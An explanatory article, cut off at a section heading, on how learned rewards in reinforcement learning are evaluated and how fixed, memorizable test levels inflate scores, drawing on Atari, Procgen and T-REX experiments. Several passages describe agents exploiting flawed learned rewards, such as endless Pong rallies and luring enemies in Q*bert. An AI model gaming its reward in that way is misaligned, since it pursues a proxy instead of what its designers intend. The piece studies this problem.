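# Memorizable test environments and the measured quality of learned rewards

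## How rewards are learned and how their quality is measured

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. In a video game, the reward is usually the score, which the designer has already defined. Most tasks people want machines to do have no such score. Nobody has a formula for a well-scrambled egg or a helpful answer, so researchers use reward learning, in which they try to infer the reward from people, either by watching what they do or by asking them which of two behaviors is better.

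Researchers usually report the success of reward learning as a single number. They pick a task whose real score they know, hide that score from the learner, train an agent on the inferred reward, and report how many points the agent scored. The number depends on the training algorithm and the test as well as the reward. If the test repeats the same levels or questions, an agent can do well even though the reward is poor.

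### A small game

In an example game, a character walks along a corridor with coins and occasional patches of spikes on the floor. At each step the player goes left, goes right or jumps. The designer gives one point for a coin and subtracts one for landing on spikes.

That scoring rule is the ground-truth reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from everything observed and done so far to a probability for each next action. "Go right, and jump when there are spikes ahead" is a policy, and so is the fixed sequence "right, right, jump, right", performed regardless of what the agent observes. A reward model is a function, now nearly always a neural network, that takes in a piece of play and outputs a number. It replaces the hidden scoring rule during training.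 Leike and colleagues describe this division of labor as learning the "What?" separately from the "How?".

One way to get a reward model is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell defined in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. For example, if an expert walks the corridor, picks up every coin and clears every spike, the algorithm looks for a reward under which this is the best possible play. Many rewards fit, such as one point per coin or, if the expert never turned back, one point per step to the right. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, because it makes all policies equally good. More demonstrations do not solve this problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal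 behavior. A reward that carries no information about the task is called a null reward. Zero is the simplest example, constants and random numbers are others, and all of them make useful baselines.

The other way is preference learning. A person watches two short clips of play and picks the better one, and the reward model is trained to predict these choices. The person doesn't need to be able to play, which matters when the agent is, for example, a simulated robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. Comparisons also tend to carry more information than demonstrations, since they show what is worse as well as what is best. However, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even infinite demonstrations or comparisons leave some ambiguity about the reward, and identifies which differences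 between reward functions each kind of data cannot reveal.

### From choices to numbers

To turn choices into rewards, one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. It applies to trajectory segments, meaning short runs of observations and actions. Write R(A) for the sum of the model's rewards over all the steps of segment A. Then

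P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Suppose the character collects three coins in clip A and two in clip B, and the reward model gives 1 per coin. Then exp(3) is about 20.09 and exp(2) about 7.39, so the predicted probability that a person would choose A is 20.09 / 27.48, or about 0.73. If the model gave 2 per coin, the rewards would be 6 and 4, and the probability would rise to about 0.88.

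Fitting adjusts the network so that the choices people made become more probable. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If the person picks B, it is 1.31, and the next update raises B's reward relative to A's.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. Sums of 103 and 102 give the same 0.73 as 3 and 2, so adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the result when the clips are equally long. But *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that, in tasks that can end early, two rewards that differ by a constant can produce identical preferences and still have different best policies. In the corridor, a bonus for every step makes it worthwhile to wait in front of the exit, while a penalty for every step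 makes it worthwhile to go straight to the exit.

### The loop of 2017

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) combined these pieces into a loop that worked with deep neural networks. The program cuts the current policy's play into clips of one to two seconds and shows pairs of them to a person, favoring pairs on which several separately trained reward networks disagree. The person marks one clip as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare. The program refits the reward networks to all the comparisons so far, while an ordinary RL algorithm trains the policy to collect more of the predicted reward. The updated policy then produces the next clips.

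To account for human error, the team assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 0.73 above to 0.71. To limit overfitting, it held out about 37% of the comparisons from each network's training and tuned the network so that its error on those stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times its error on the training comparisons.

The tests were eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. With 700 human comparisons per task, results on the robot tasks came close to those of ordinary RL with the true reward. With 1,400 artificial comparisons, generated by a program from the true reward, they were slightly better than ordinary RL, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behavior that usually leads to success. The Atari games were harder, and the human runs used 5,500 comparisons per game. Artificial comparisons matched or nearly matched ordinary RL on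 BeamRider and Pong, but never on Breakout or Space Invaders. With human comparisons, the agent failed to get past the first level of Q\*bert, but it beat the RL baseline on the racing game Enduro because the labelers gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Each human result came from a single run.

In the best-remembered example, from 2017, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons of video clips. This took less than an hour of human time, and no one had written a reward for the behavior. It was much more complex than anything previously taught from human feedback. Language-model developers later adopted the same method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with prompts and answers in place of video clips.

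If a robot task ends as soon as the robot falls over, even an agent that sees no reward can learn part of the goal, so Christiano and colleagues replaced such endings with penalties. Their main curves, however, all measure policy performance, using the true score of the policy trained alongside the reward model.

### Three measures

That kind of score is the oldest measure in the field. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists it as the rollout method, which is common in IRL. Researchers train a policy on the learned reward, run it, and add up the ground-truth reward it earns, a total known as the return. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) observes that researchers in preference learning have mostly graded the agent that generated the clips. This is a sensible measure for someone who only wants a policy for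 that exact environment, but as a grade for the reward it mixes several factors, whether the score is good or bad. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) separates four causes of a bad score: the reward model does not fit the comparisons, the agent fails to maximize the learned reward, people mislabel clips, or people want something other than what the game counts.

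Measuring accuracy on held-out comparisons does not involve the policy. Researchers keep some labeled pairs out of training and count how often the reward model ranks them as the labels do. This requires labels but no ground-truth reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the primary metric for language models, where nobody has the ground truth.

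Accuracy misses two things. The first is the distance between rewards, because accuracy measures only their order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly. For example, it might give 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 to the three answers that a language model is likely to write, and use the rest of its range on answers that the model almost never writes. The order is perfect, but the rewards for likely answers differ too little for the policy to improve quickly. In the theorem, the minimum training time grows as the variance of rewards over likely answers shrinks, with an exponent of −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the bound ten times as long. The same reward model may separate another language model's answers well. Shang and colleagues add that some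 errors help, such as a low reward for a mediocre answer on which the policy would otherwise get stuck.

Accuracy's second limitation is that it depends on the choice of pairs. During training, the reward model scores the current policy's outputs, but a benchmark's pairs come from elsewhere. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy may mislead when the pairs differ a lot from those outputs.

Accuracy seems to be a limited guide to how well a reward model will train a policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy was related to policy regret, the shortfall of the trained policy, but that regret varied considerably among reward models of similar accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models with benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5. Policies trained against them with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy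 came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. Eight models with such close results are limited evidence, but they show that a 13-point lead on the benchmark may make little difference after training. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning and also found that accuracy predicted later performance weakly. A score that also checked the reasoning predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark, which is consistent with the suspicion that reward models often pick the right answer for a wrong reason.

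The remaining measure is correlation with the ground-truth reward, which can be calculated only where a ground-truth reward exists. Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the game's own reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. A perfect reward model would put the points on a straight line. In Q\*bert, the model trained on human comparisons missed fine distinctions over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but its reward closely matched the game's over 1,000 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learned reward failed to match the game's, partly because the annotator penalized dying, which the game does not do.

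A correlation between the learned and true rewards is measured on particular behavior, and it may not hold after training changes that behavior. In a traffic example from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), higher average speed goes with shorter commutes across ordinary human driving, so average speed seems a reasonable proxy for commuting time. But a policy optimized for average speed did worse on the true reward than the human drivers. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a related method that compares how the learned and true rewards rank a set of trajectories, without training a policy. This takes less compute and also tests the lower part of the ranking, which a policy's score barely reflects, but it requires a large and varied set of trajectories.

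### Memorizable environments

None of the three measures specifies how similar the test may be to the training. A memorizable environment is a test setting that repeats so closely that a system can score well by recalling specifics. The corridor is memorizable if the coins and spikes always lie on the same squares, because a system can then get full marks by repeating "right, right, jump, right" without looking at where they are. If the layout changes, the same moves take it into the spikes.

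Such settings were long the norm. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recounts that classical RL concentrated on learning within a single environment, where "generalizing" meant coping with unfamiliar situations inside it. Atari games, the usual test environments for reward learning, repeat the same levels in the same order. For this reason, Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick suspected in *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, a 2020 AI Safety Camp project, that agents had been memorizing levels instead of learning to play. The usual remedy is procedural generation, in which a program randomly generates a new corridor for every game. Researchers can then train an agent on some corridors and test it on others. The drop in score from the training corridors to the test corridors is the generalization gap.

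In a reward-learning experiment, other components besides the policy can memorize. A policy that has memorized a sequence of moves will score well in the corridor it trained in, whatever the reward model has learned about coins, as long as the reward led it to the right path at some point in training.

A reward model can also memorize features of its training environment. If the good clips in the training data mostly come from a stretch of corridor with a blue wall, the wall predicts the labels about as well as the coin does. Features like this, which accompany the right answer without making it right, are called shortcuts. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found one in the submarine game Seaquest, where the reward network depended most on the score display. The network only had to detect that the digits changed, not read them. Ibarz and colleagues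 had blacked out the score in their Atari experiments to prevent this. Held-out comparisons from the same game are poor at exposing shortcuts, because the blue wall and the score display appear in them too. The held-out 37% in the 2017 experiments could therefore reveal a network that had memorized individual clips, but was unlikely to reveal one that had memorized the level.

With language models, both the policy and the reward model usually start from a network already trained on a large part of the internet, which may have included the test questions and their answers. Collecting new human comparisons does not fix this problem, known as contamination. The test questions themselves have to be new, ideally written after the underlying model's training data was collected.

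### Why a good policy is weak evidence of a good reward

Even without memorization, judging a learned reward by the policy it produces can go wrong in two ways. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a direct distance between rewards, points out that a correct reward can look bad because the RL algorithm failed to optimize it. A wrong reward can also look good, which is the more troublesome error here. Suppose an agent can reach three places, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward ranks A first, but C above B. The agent goes to A and gets a perfect score. If A is then blocked, the agent goes to C, the place the user likes least.

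A fixed test never blocks the way to A. In the unchanging corridor, a reward of one point per coin and a reward of one point per step to the right can lead to the same walk, and more testing in that corridor won't tell them apart.

Training the reward model and policy together also hides errors. The reward model only has to be right about the policy's current behavior, since the next batch of comparisons can correct any errors that emerge. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all their comparisons at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on frozen, finished reward models, and in some games the scores collapsed. McKinney and colleagues conclude that a method that produces a good policy but an unusable reward has not really learned a reward. It has used the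 reward model only as a means of learning a policy from preferences.

The clearest case comes from a tiny gridworld in which Michaud and colleagues could find out what the reward network computed. The agent got 1 point for covering a green goal block, which was placed at random in one of two corners. The network was trained directly on the true reward, without noisy human labels. The researchers fed it edited images and found that it gave a high reward whenever no goal block was visible. In normal play this rule gives the correct reward, because the agent hides the block by standing on it. But when the researchers deleted the block from the image, the network output a value close to 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. When they put a block in each corner, it output roughly 0 for an agent that had just reached one of them, with the other still visible.

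Policies trained on this reward did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true one. This held even in the two-goal version, where the network's outputs were plainly wrong, because covering one block still left fewer in sight than covering none. Michaud and colleagues then describe a world in which the learned reward would fail. If the world also contained an object that removed all the goal blocks when touched, an agent following the learned reward would go straight to it and get a true score of zero.

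## Policies that memorize fixed levels

To judge how far a score reflects the learned reward, researchers need to know how much of that score an agent can earn by memorizing levels. The cleanest experiments test this without reward learning. Researchers give the agent the ground-truth reward, train it on some levels and test it on others. If the score drops on the test levels, a faulty reward model can't be the cause, because the experiment doesn't use one.

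### Atari games and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, so almost every game in the standard Atari test suite starts in the same state, and the same sequence of button presses always has the same outcome (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, 2017).

Some of these researchers had written a program, the Brute, to exploit this. It stores its past play as a branching tree, follows the best branch found so far, and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one. Because nothing varies, the program can learn a branch's exact value from one visit. After 50 million frames, the Brute averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, while DQN, the first algorithm to reach human-level play in a large share of Atari games, averaged 3,501. In Space Invaders, the Brute scored 1,432 and DQN 673. Memorization did not work in every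 game, and in Freeway the Brute scored only 1.1 to DQN's 32.2. But in an earlier comparison under different rules, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions. At every step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorized sequence that changes action ten times then has about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of running exactly as planned. With sticky actions, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN lost about a tenth of its score in Asterix and gained slightly in Space Invaders.

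An older remedy for memorization was to begin each game with a random number of idle steps, up to 30. *First return, then explore* (2020) points out that this leaves only 30 possible starting states, which makes memorization harder but still possible. It also notes that many researchers were still using this method. In Freeway, the idle steps have no effect.

Sticky actions affect the scores of ordinary learning agents more than their ranking. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for RL research, found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and its successor Rainbow, but Rainbow still outperformed DQN.

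Sticky actions also don't change the level, so an agent can still memorize a reaction to each screen. In the corridor from the first section, it might learn to jump whenever it sees a cracked brick that lies just before the spikes. A sticky action may delay the agent by a step, but the brick is still in view and the agent still jumps in time. In a corridor without that brick, it walks into the spikes.

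Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) argue in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that sticky actions deal only superficially with the underlying problem, which is that agents keep meeting near-identical states. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) had already found some evidence for this in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents could memorize particular randomly generated mazes, and sticky actions and random starting points often failed to prevent it.

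### Training on a single level

The simplest way to detect this kind of memorization is to train an agent on one level and test it on another. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) did this in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, using a small game modeled on the dungeons of *The Legend of Zelda*. The player has to fetch a key and leave through a door without being killed, and the game comes with five levels designed by hand.

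After 60 million steps on the first level, the agent averaged 6.97 points there, out of a possible 8. On the other four levels it averaged −0.45, −0.53, 0.07 and −0.58. Random button presses scored 0.17, −0.11, −0.07 and 0.18 on the same levels, so the trained agent did worse than chance on three of the four. Training on four levels at once helped a little. The agent did well on all four, but scored only 1.91 out of 8 on the fifth.

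Justesen and colleagues also trained agents with a random generator that made a new level for every game. In Zelda, these agents scored 3.56 out of a possible 6.87 on unseen levels generated at the hardest setting. That score is mediocre, but it reflects a general skill and is far above the 0.51 of the agent trained on the first level.

In Frogs, a version of *Frogger*, an agent trained on generated levels of gradually increasing difficulty won 57% of games on the hardest unseen generated levels, but none on the five human-designed levels. A test on held-out generated levels therefore only measures performance on the kinds of levels that the generator produces.

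### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI measured how varied training levels must be before memorizing them becomes useless. Their paper, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), introduced CoinRun, a game in which the character starts at the far left and has to reach a single coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill on contact. The coin is the only reward. The team trained separate agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. They also ran a similar experiment on random mazes, in which the agent sees only the squares around it.

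The table gives the percentage of levels solved by agents with IMPALA, the larger of the two main network designs in the study.

| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, unseen levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |

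An agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels had training scores high enough to suggest it had mastered the game, but it solved only 66.6% of unseen levels. Even that figure may overstate the agent's skill, because some levels require little. In a later and harder version of CoinRun, a policy trained with the screen blanked out still scored about 5 out of 10. In the mazes, the gap between performance on training levels and unseen levels nearly closed only when the training set reached 64,000 levels.

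The CoinRun experiments also weaken the case against random noise, because they suggest that noise can help an agent that already sees some variety. When Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent on 500 levels, replacing some of its actions with random ones improved its score on unseen levels more than any standard method against overfitting they tried, such as randomly switching off parts of the network. They expected the size of the effect to vary a lot between games, which may explain why noise had less effect in the mazes that Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues used.

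CoinRun was only one game, so in 2019 OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16. They include a space shooter, several mazes and a game about a fish that eats smaller fish. In each game, a program randomly varies features such as the layout, the graphics, and where and when objects appear. Within a level, however, the same moves always lead to the same result. Sticky actions instead add randomness to the moves while the level stays fixed.

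Cobbe and colleagues built training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for each of the 16 games. They trained agents on each set with PPO for 200 million steps and tested them on unseen levels, with four runs per setting. In almost every game, the agents strongly overfitted the small training sets. Closing the generalization gap took as many as 10,000 levels. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the release announcement, reports that agents begin to generalize at 500 to 1,000 training levels in all 16 games.

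In many games, the training score also rose once the set of levels passed a certain size, even though a larger training set is normally harder to fit. The team suggests that a large set contains a natural curriculum, in which the agent learns skills on easy levels that it can use on hard ones. If so, memorization, which agents resort to when there are few levels, isn't the best way to get a high training score in these games.

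In some games, though, agents trained on 500 levels had a small gap only because they played badly on both the training levels and the new ones.

### A fixed sequence of levels

Cobbe and colleagues then set up Procgen to resemble Atari. Every game went through the same levels in the same order and ended the first time the agent failed. Agents could go on without limit, but they rarely got past the twentieth level. The team used the easy difficulty setting to give agents a better chance.

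Cobbe and colleagues concluded that their agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general, and that the training curves gave an illusion of progress. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels during training, and their scores climbed as they would in an Atari experiment. The scores collapsed when the team made a single change for the test, choosing the sequence of levels at random.

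The result fits the earlier experiment on the number of levels. An agent that rarely gets past level 20 has trained on about 20 levels at most, far fewer than the 500 or more it needs. It has also spent disproportionate time on the first few, since every game starts with them.

How far the result applies to Atari is less certain. Procgen changes the backgrounds and graphics from level to level, so a new Procgen level probably looks less familiar than a rearranged Atari level would. Cobbe and colleagues call the setup an approximate imitation. The experiment shows that an agent's score on a fixed sequence can rise while the agent has almost no general skill, but it doesn't measure how much general skill any particular Atari agent has.

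### Procgen in 2025 and 2026

Agents trained from scratch on Procgen still have a clear generalization gap. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports significant differences between PPO's training and test scores in all the games. The test has hardly changed since Procgen's creators recommended training on 200 levels for 25 million steps in the easy setting. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still trains on the first 200 levels of each game and tests on later levels.

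*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for agents trained on 200 levels. A score of 1 is the best possible, and 0 is roughly what an agent can get without seeing the screen. Most of the agents scored about 0.9 on the training levels, but the best score on unseen levels was 0.674.

The team achieved that result by giving the agents sharper images. Procgen's images are normally 64 by 64 pixels, which blurs small objects. With a network suited to larger images, raising the resolution from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels narrowed the gap from about 0.3 to 0.23, while training scores changed little. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from low resolution, which an agent can compensate for by recall on levels it knows.

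Averages over 16 games can hide a complete failure in one of them. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared trained agents with random play on the same levels. In Heist, a maze game in which the player collects keys to reach a gem, each level is worth either 10 points or nothing. After 25 million training steps, the agents averaged 6.94 on their training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play. On unseen levels, they averaged 3.00, compared with 3.15 for random play. The agents showed a measurable advantage over random play only on the 200 levels they had trained on.

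These were modest runs by an independent researcher, but the original Procgen results for Heist are similar, with a score of about 2 on unseen levels. The failure may be partly fixable, since Trumpp and colleagues identify blurred images as a bottleneck in games including Heist.

Keshari also found that the same trained policy can score well above or clearly below random play, depending on how it picks its actions during the test. It can either draw each action at random according to its learned probabilities or always take the most likely one. In Miner, a digging game, agents trained for 8 million steps scored 5.93 on unseen levels when they drew from their probabilities and 0.60 when they took the most likely action, while random play scored 1.17. Among the published Procgen codebases that Keshari checked, eleven test on unseen levels. All eleven draw from the probabilities for agents of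 this kind, but nine do so without any explicit setting at the point of testing.

### Training on a scrambled reward

All these experiments used a correct reward and tested how the policy handled new levels. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) scrambled the reward instead. They adapted a test from image classification, in which researchers assign random labels to the training images to see whether a network can memorize the labels.

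Zhang and colleagues divided the possible states of a simulated task into three equal zones. Each zone had a probability, from 10% to 100%, of receiving a random multiplier between −1 and 1, which applied to any reward the agent earned there. The multipliers were fixed for each starting state but differed between starting states. They trained agents on the scrambled reward and graded them by the original one.

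With a single starting state, the agents learned the scrambled reward both in Cartpole, where they balance a pole on a moving cart, and in Thrower, where a simulated arm throws a ball at a target. With 100 starting states, there were 100 sets of multipliers, too many for the network to memorize, so the agents mostly learned the original reward, which all the sets had in common.

Variety protected the agents here because the errors were random and differed from one start to the next. But a reward model that has learned to reward the wrong thing may do so on every level, in which case adding levels won't average out the mistake.

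Cartpole's true reward is one point for every step until the pole falls, so almost any reward that encourages the agent to keep going will also teach it to balance. Zhang and colleagues mention in a footnote that a policy that finds and pursues any positive reward, even a random one, will do well on the original task. For the fully scrambled reward, they describe a collapse in performance with 100 starting states, which is hard to reconcile with their statement in an appendix that agents still did quite well. In either case, a high score on Cartpole's true reward is poor evidence that the training reward was right.

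The variety needed also differed widely between tasks. With the correct reward, about 10 starting states were enough for Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and 5 were enough for Thrower. When the researchers put five boxes in Thrower and told the agent which one to hit, a gap remained even with 100 starting states. In a task where the agent had to uncover and recognize handwritten digits, a gap remained even with 10,000 training images.

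### A wrong reward with full marks

A small example shows how a fixed level can hide a consistent error in the reward. Suppose a corridor has seven squares, with the character starting on square 1, spikes on squares 3 and 6, and a coin on square 7. The character can step one square left or right, or jump two squares to the right. The game ends after four moves, or earlier if the character lands on spikes. The ground-truth reward is 1 point for reaching the coin.

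Only one sequence reaches the coin in time: right, jump, right, jump. It takes the character to squares 2, 4, 5 and 7.

Now suppose that a reward model ignores the coin and gives 1 point for every square the character moves to the right. The same four moves earn 6 points, and no other sequence earns as much. If the character jumps at once, it lands on the spikes at square 3 with 2 points. If it goes right and then jumps twice, it lands on the spikes at square 6 with 5 points. "Reach the coin" and "move right" therefore have the same best policy. An agent that masters either reward gets the full 1 point from the ground truth, even though "move right" is the wrong reward.

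The two rewards lead to different behavior in another corridor, where the character starts on square 4, the coin is on square 1, and there are no spikes. A new agent trained there with the coin reward walks left and collects the coin, while one trained with the move-right reward walks away from the coin and scores 0.

Generating new levels will not expose the error unless the generator varies a feature that separates the learned reward from the intended one. Suppose a program produces 10,000 corridors with spikes in different places, but always puts the coin at the right-hand end. An agent with the move-right reward can no longer rely on a memorized sequence of moves. It has to watch for spikes, and it may learn to avoid them so well that it collects the coin in every unseen corridor too. Its generalization gap would then be zero even though its reward is still wrong. CoinRun has the same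 weakness because its coin is always at the far right, which is why researchers later moved the coin.

The experiments on Atari, CoinRun and Procgen used no learned rewards. They show that policies memorize fixed levels, so scores in reward learning may be inflated, but they can't show that any published score was. The learned reward probably deserves some credit for a high score, since it usually has to lead the agent to a good sequence of actions before the agent can memorize it. A high score in a fixed game is therefore some evidence that the reward was right along one path through the game. To find out whether the reward is right elsewhere, researchers have to learn it on levels that change, as Makiievskyi and colleagues set out to do with Procgen.

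## Re-creating an Atari reward-learning method on generated levels

Makiievskyi and colleagues built their project around T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), a method from *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019). Ordinary IRL treats the demonstrations as near-optimal, so an agent that learns from a bad player usually plays badly too. T-REX looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, and an agent that pursues this reward can outperform all of them. The ranking also rules out the all-zero reward, which would give every demonstration the same total.

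### How T-REX works

The method starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues used 12 complete playthroughs by a PPO agent at different stages of its training, ordered by true score. Twelve demonstrations make only 66 pairs (12 × 11 / 2), which is very little data for a network that has to interpret images.

T-REX therefore cuts the demonstrations into snippets. It picks two demonstrations, takes a random snippet of 50 to 100 observations from each, and labels the one from the higher-ranked demonstration as better, regardless of what happens in either snippet. For most games, this turned 66 comparisons into 6,000 training pairs.

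A neural network then learns to predict these labels using the Bradley-Terry formula. It takes four consecutive frames, with the score and number of lives blacked out, and outputs a reward. Once the network is trained, the team passes each reward through a sigmoid function, which maps it to a number between 0 and 1, and uses PPO to train a new policy on the result for 50 million frames without further feedback.

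The snippet labels are often wrong. Suppose demonstration A picks up a coin in 5 of its 10 snippets and demonstration B in 2 of its 10, and T-REX draws one snippet from each at random and labels A's as better. The label is right in the 40% of draws where only A's snippet has a coin (0.5 × 0.8) and wrong in the 10% where only B's does (0.5 × 0.2). In the other 50%, the two snippets are equally good, but the label still favors A's.

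For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues required the snippet from the better demonstration to start no earlier than the snippet from the worse one. This improved the results, probably because it avoids comparing the end of a bad game with the start of a good one and encourages a reward that rises as the player gets further.

But the rule also makes elapsed time an almost perfect predictor of the labels. A network that ignored the game and output the number of steps since the start would match every label except where both snippets start at the same step. For example, if the worse snippet starts at step 100 and the better one at step 160, every observation in the better snippet gets 60 more than its counterpart, so the network's ranking matches the label.

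### Results on robots and Atari games

Brown and colleagues first tried T-REX on three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. With nine poor demonstrations, the HalfCheetah robot covered a distance of 46.9, compared with 12.5 in the best demonstration. The one-legged Hopper covered 15.1, compared with 3.7 in the best demonstration and 15.9 for an agent trained on the true reward. T-REX did less well on Ant, a four-legged robot. With 40 demonstrations, Ant covered only 7.3, compared with 54.6 in the best demonstration. The robots also received a penalty for effort, but the team checked that this penalty alone did not make them move forward.

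On Atari, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. The team then repeated the experiment with rankings from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers compared videos of the demonstrations, and the last column of the table shows how often their majority choice agreed with the true ranking.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Workers' accuracy |
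|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

These scores somewhat overstate typical performance, because each is the average of the best of three training runs. They are still impressive for 12 demonstrations, given that Christiano and colleagues had needed thousands of comparisons per game.

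On Beam Rider, the workers' choices were only moderately better than coin flips, yet the agent scored slightly more than it did with the true ranking. Workers may have erred mostly on pairs of similar quality, where a mistake does little harm. Much of the score also may not have depended on the details of the ranking. In the robot tasks, ranking the demonstrations by when the learning agent had produced them worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases.

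Besides measuring policy scores, Brown and colleagues compared the learned and true rewards on playthroughs much better than any of the demonstrations, and found a good match in five of the eight games. The exceptions were Hero, where the agent scored nothing, Pong, where the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner, and Q\*bert. The Q\*bert agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration, so its reward would have looked like the best of the eight if judged by agent score alone, but it matched the true reward poorly. The agent had found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which never happened in the demonstrations.

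T-REX also learned from novice human players. It beat their best demonstrations in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Ms. Pac-Man or Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must navigate a maze and balance several goals.

### Rebuilding T-REX for Procgen

In T-REX's Atari experiments, the demonstrations and the new policies came from the same fixed games. Makiievskyi and colleagues wanted to know whether the method would also work when every demonstration came from a different level. They chose T-REX partly because its code was public and it needed no human feedback during training.

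The researchers rebuilt the Atari reward-learning method for CoinRun and three other Procgen games. StarPilot is a side-scrolling shooter, and in BigFish a small fish grows by eating other fish. In FruitBot, the player gains points for fruit and loses points for other items, such as eggs and ice cream.

The team first trained PPO agents on the true reward and saved copies of them during training. For each game, they then recorded one demonstration on each of 2,000 different levels. A randomly chosen copy played each level, so the set included both good and bad play. They kept 500 demonstrations for testing and drew training sets from the other 1,500. These sets came in nine sizes, from 9 to 1,000 demonstrations, with five runs at each size. The team expected reward models trained on few demonstrations to overfit and those trained on many to do better.

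They graded the reward models by correlation with the game's own reward and by accuracy, the share of snippet pairs in which the model gave more reward to the snippet from the higher-scoring demonstration. A model can have high accuracy but low correlation because accuracy relies on the same kind of inherited labels as training, and these labels can be wrong about what happens in a snippet. They also tried to use EPIC, which directly measures the distance between two rewards, but could not get it to work with their code.

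The reward models were reasonably accurate, but the correlations were erratic and some were strongly negative, meaning the model tended to give more reward where the game gave less. In a few exploratory runs, policies trained on the learned rewards did very poorly. The team's write-up is an unfinished draft with placeholders where the plots should be, so it gives no figures for these results. It is also unclear whether 1,000 demonstrations worked better than 9.

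### A reward for elapsed time

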